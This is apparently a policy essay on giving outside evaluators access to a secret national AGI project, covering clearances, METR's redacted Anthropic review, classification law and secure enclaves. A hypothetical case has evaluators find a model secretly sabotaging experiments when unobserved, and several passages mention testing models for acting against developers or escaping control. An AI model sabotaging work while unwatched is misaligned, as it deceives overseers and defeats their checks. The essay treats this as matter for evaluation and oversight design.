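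Training records are the hardest material to show outside evaluators in a secure room. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats technical information as the greatest security risk, but warns that auditors who can't see it can't vouch for the model. Governance documents are much less risky, so a cautious project could start by showing outsiders its safety rules and the records of who approved what, after removing any intelligence about China.

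### Ten evaluators and one model

Suppose the project's work is Top Secret, and it has trained a model that it wants its own researchers to start using. Before they do, the project asks a nonprofit like METR to send ten people to examine the model. Seven are US citizens who have never had a clearance, and three are foreigners.

In 2004 Congress told agencies to decide 90% of clearance applications within an average of 60 days. In early 2025 a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, according to official figures that exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The Pentagon's clearance agency has since been working through a backlog, so the wait may be shorter now. AI Frontiers says that a standard background check can take "months, even years".

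If the seven Americans applied in early January 2027 and their applications took eight months, they could start in early September. But the team can't start until its last member is approved. If each has a one in ten chance of being in the slowest tenth of applicants, the chance that at least one is in that group is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The real figure is probably higher, because AI researchers often have foreign colleagues and relatives, which gives investigators more to check.

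The three foreigners would stay at home, because the special authorizations for people who aren't US citizens go no higher than Secret.

If testing takes 20 business days, the remaining seven might finish in early October, nine months after the project asked for help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did until late 2025. At that pace, nine months would bring as much progress as 18 months did before. The project would have replaced the model long before October, or used it without waiting for the evaluation.

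So the government would have to clear evaluators before it needed them. It could, for instance, keep a pool of 30 or 40 and call on ten at a time. Temporary clearances, which agencies can grant after a few initial checks, would help with less sensitive work but usually don't cover the most closely held secrets. The fast private vetting that the Harrises propose for the project's own staff would also help.

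With a pool in place, the ten could arrive within days. They would leave their phones outside and work at terminals connected to the model. Eight of them might test the model, with and without its safeguards, while the other two read the training records and interviewed the people who wrote them. The eight wouldn't need to learn how the project trained the model unless a result depended on it. This arrangement would meet nearly all the technical needs in the table and give the ten much better access than outsiders usually had to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

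Suppose the team finds that the model sometimes sabotages experiments when it thinks nobody is checking, but the project's leaders say the experiments failed for ordinary reasons. Access to the room would still leave three problems unsolved.

The first is who the evaluators are. The nonprofit may have wanted a researcher known for finding faults that others miss, but who couldn't get a clearance or didn't want one. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) were already worried that evaluators were too few, too similar and not independent enough in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Vetting would shrink the field further and favour people who expect to need the government's approval again.

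Another team should also be able to repeat the tests, especially when the results are disputed. In ordinary science, anyone with the equipment can try. For a national AGI project, the second team would need clearances and the same version of the model, which the project might have altered or deleted. CAISI could send a team, but it answers to the same president as the project.

The evaluators would also need the government's permission to tell anyone outside the project what they found. If the project's work was compartmented, as it probably would be, they would have to submit any related writing for review before publishing it. Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets, not opinions, but a finding like "the model sabotages experiments" could easily count as a secret.

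### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No outside evaluator is known to have been inside a secret AGI project, but METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 comes fairly close. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and how employees used AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but got free use of its models for the work.

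METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic could remove anything from the report that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down, which are the algorithmic insights that RAND wants labs to protect. A national project would remove them for the same reason, except that its rival would be China instead of OpenAI and Google.

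METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take a great deal on trust, but they know roughly how much. In a classified project, a table like this might also be classified.

The public still learned something from METR's conclusion, even without most of the evidence behind it. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic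 that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold, which nobody outside could have worked out from the public version.

The arrangement also had weaknesses that a government project would probably share. Anthropic agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, then dropped the check partway through. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should want to see the full report and backs another writer's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Congress could also subpoena a secret project's report, but only if it knew the report existed.

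Some subjects need much less redaction. Earlier in the year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to see whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is probably because a test of whether a model lies reveals little about how to build one, unlike a study of research speed. An AGI project could therefore publish a good deal about its models' behaviour without helping China to copy them. Tests of whether a model can design weapons would need more secrecy, because the answers can be dangerous.

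### Whether AI research could be born secret

Under present law, AI research can't be "born secret" the way nuclear weapons research is. The Atomic Energy Act covers information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. New methods for training language models fall into none of these categories, however powerful the models.

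If a model correctly worked out part of a nuclear bomb design during a safety test, the Atomic Energy Act could still treat the answer as "born secret", even though no official had ever classified it and the evaluator had never signed anything. This is one reason for labs to work with the Energy Department when they test models' nuclear knowledge.

Other laws only partly cover AI research. A national project could classify its own work from the first day, although President Obama's order on classification bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. The Invention Secrecy Act covers only patent applications, so a lab can avoid it by not filing one. Export controls can keep unpublished technology from foreigners, as Anthropic found with Fable, but they mostly don't apply to published research.

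Congress would have to pass a new law to make all advanced AI research secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and that law would raise an unresolved constitutional question. In 1979, *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked it under the Atomic Energy Act. While the magazine appealed, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the government can forbid private citizens to publish nuclear ideas they worked out for themselves. The government's case would be weaker for AI, because thousands of people publish AI research every month and most of it has nothing to do with weapons.

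A law like this would affect people outside the national project more than the project itself, which can already keep its own secrets. A university researcher who found a dangerous ability in a model that anyone can download might commit a crime by describing it. The law could stop METR from publishing even about models the project had no part in. Congress could avoid much of this harm by limiting the law to training methods and exempting reports of how models behave.

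### Whether cleared outsiders are enough

People who study AI evaluation disagree about how much the public needs to see. Their arguments so far are mostly about private companies, but they apply even more strongly to a secret project.

Some think outside experts can examine the secrets and report their conclusions to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and to firms that may buy them. Most readers couldn't interpret an AI lab's raw data anyway. Anthropic takes a similar view in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Because some of the information could help malicious people, Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Brundage and colleagues think the highest level of assurance may require evaluators with security clearances, because some of the relevant facts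 are national secrets. On this view, a clearance gives evaluators more information without making them less independent.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that other scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think they should have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. She argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a lazy one, and companies can get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Publishing the evidence also involves people who would suffer from a catastrophe but wouldn't get rich from faster AI development.

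The case for relying on cleared experts is weakest in its comparison with financial auditors. Auditors check a company's accounts against rules shared across their profession. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two honest teams could disagree about the same evidence. A secret verdict is more trustworthy when the test is well understood. The public can reasonably take the word of seven cleared people who find that a model helps novices make a pathogen, but if they find that the model has no hidden goals, other scientists would want to know how they could tell.

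Security officials can reply that every additional person with access, including an outside evaluator, is another target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. It also reports using precautions similar to an intelligence agency's, including six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models. But a nonprofit can't match the defences of a level 5 data centre, so its staff would have to read the project's secrets on site.

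A more radical answer is to give up secrecy. The group behind *AI 2027* has proposed a deal in which the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research and agree on what to ban. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this the "beating heart" of the group's plan. The deal would remove most of the obstacles to outside evaluation, but a government that had started a project to beat China would be unlikely to volunteer first.

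### Ways to let outsiders in

Anthropic already uses supervised access on its own premises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six a workspace and company equipment, so they can use internal tools without taking data home. A national project could do the same in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). It could also borrow the "clean team" from company takeovers, a group that reads the other firm's secrets and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AGI project's clean team would read the training records and promise not to work for another AI developer for some years.

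A secure enclave can reduce how much the project and outside evaluators have to trust each other. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the chip's owner see inside. The project would load the encrypted model, and the evaluators would load their encrypted test questions. The enclave would then run the test and release only the results both sides had agreed on beforehand, so the evaluators wouldn't get the weights and the project couldn't study the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this, but Brundage and colleagues note that it has only worked on small systems that were not in real use. It also suits fixed tests better than open-ended investigation, where evaluators choose each question after seeing the last answer.

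Some checks don't require access to the secret model. Cleared evaluators could publish their test methods, and outside scientists could try them on public models and look for flaws. This might show that a test was bad, but it wouldn't confirm the result for the secret model. To check that result, the project could keep an unaltered copy of each model it had tested and let a second cleared team, perhaps from an allied government, repeat the tests. The board and auditors in Hastings-Woodhouse's design could then compare the two reports.

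Technology helps outside evaluators least with publication, because the obstacle is getting permission. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the organization's leaders and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. For a national project, Congress could require by law that its committees get the full report and that the public get a summary within, say, 60 days. The summary would include the evaluators' verdict, how long they had, what access the project refused, and whether their conclusions depended on anything the government had removed. METR already has the right to disclose the last of these at Anthropic. The government could remove technical details from the summary but not the verdict.

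A project might still withhold records to get a better verdict. To address this, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing that the auditor should count a refusal of access against the organization unless it has a good reason.
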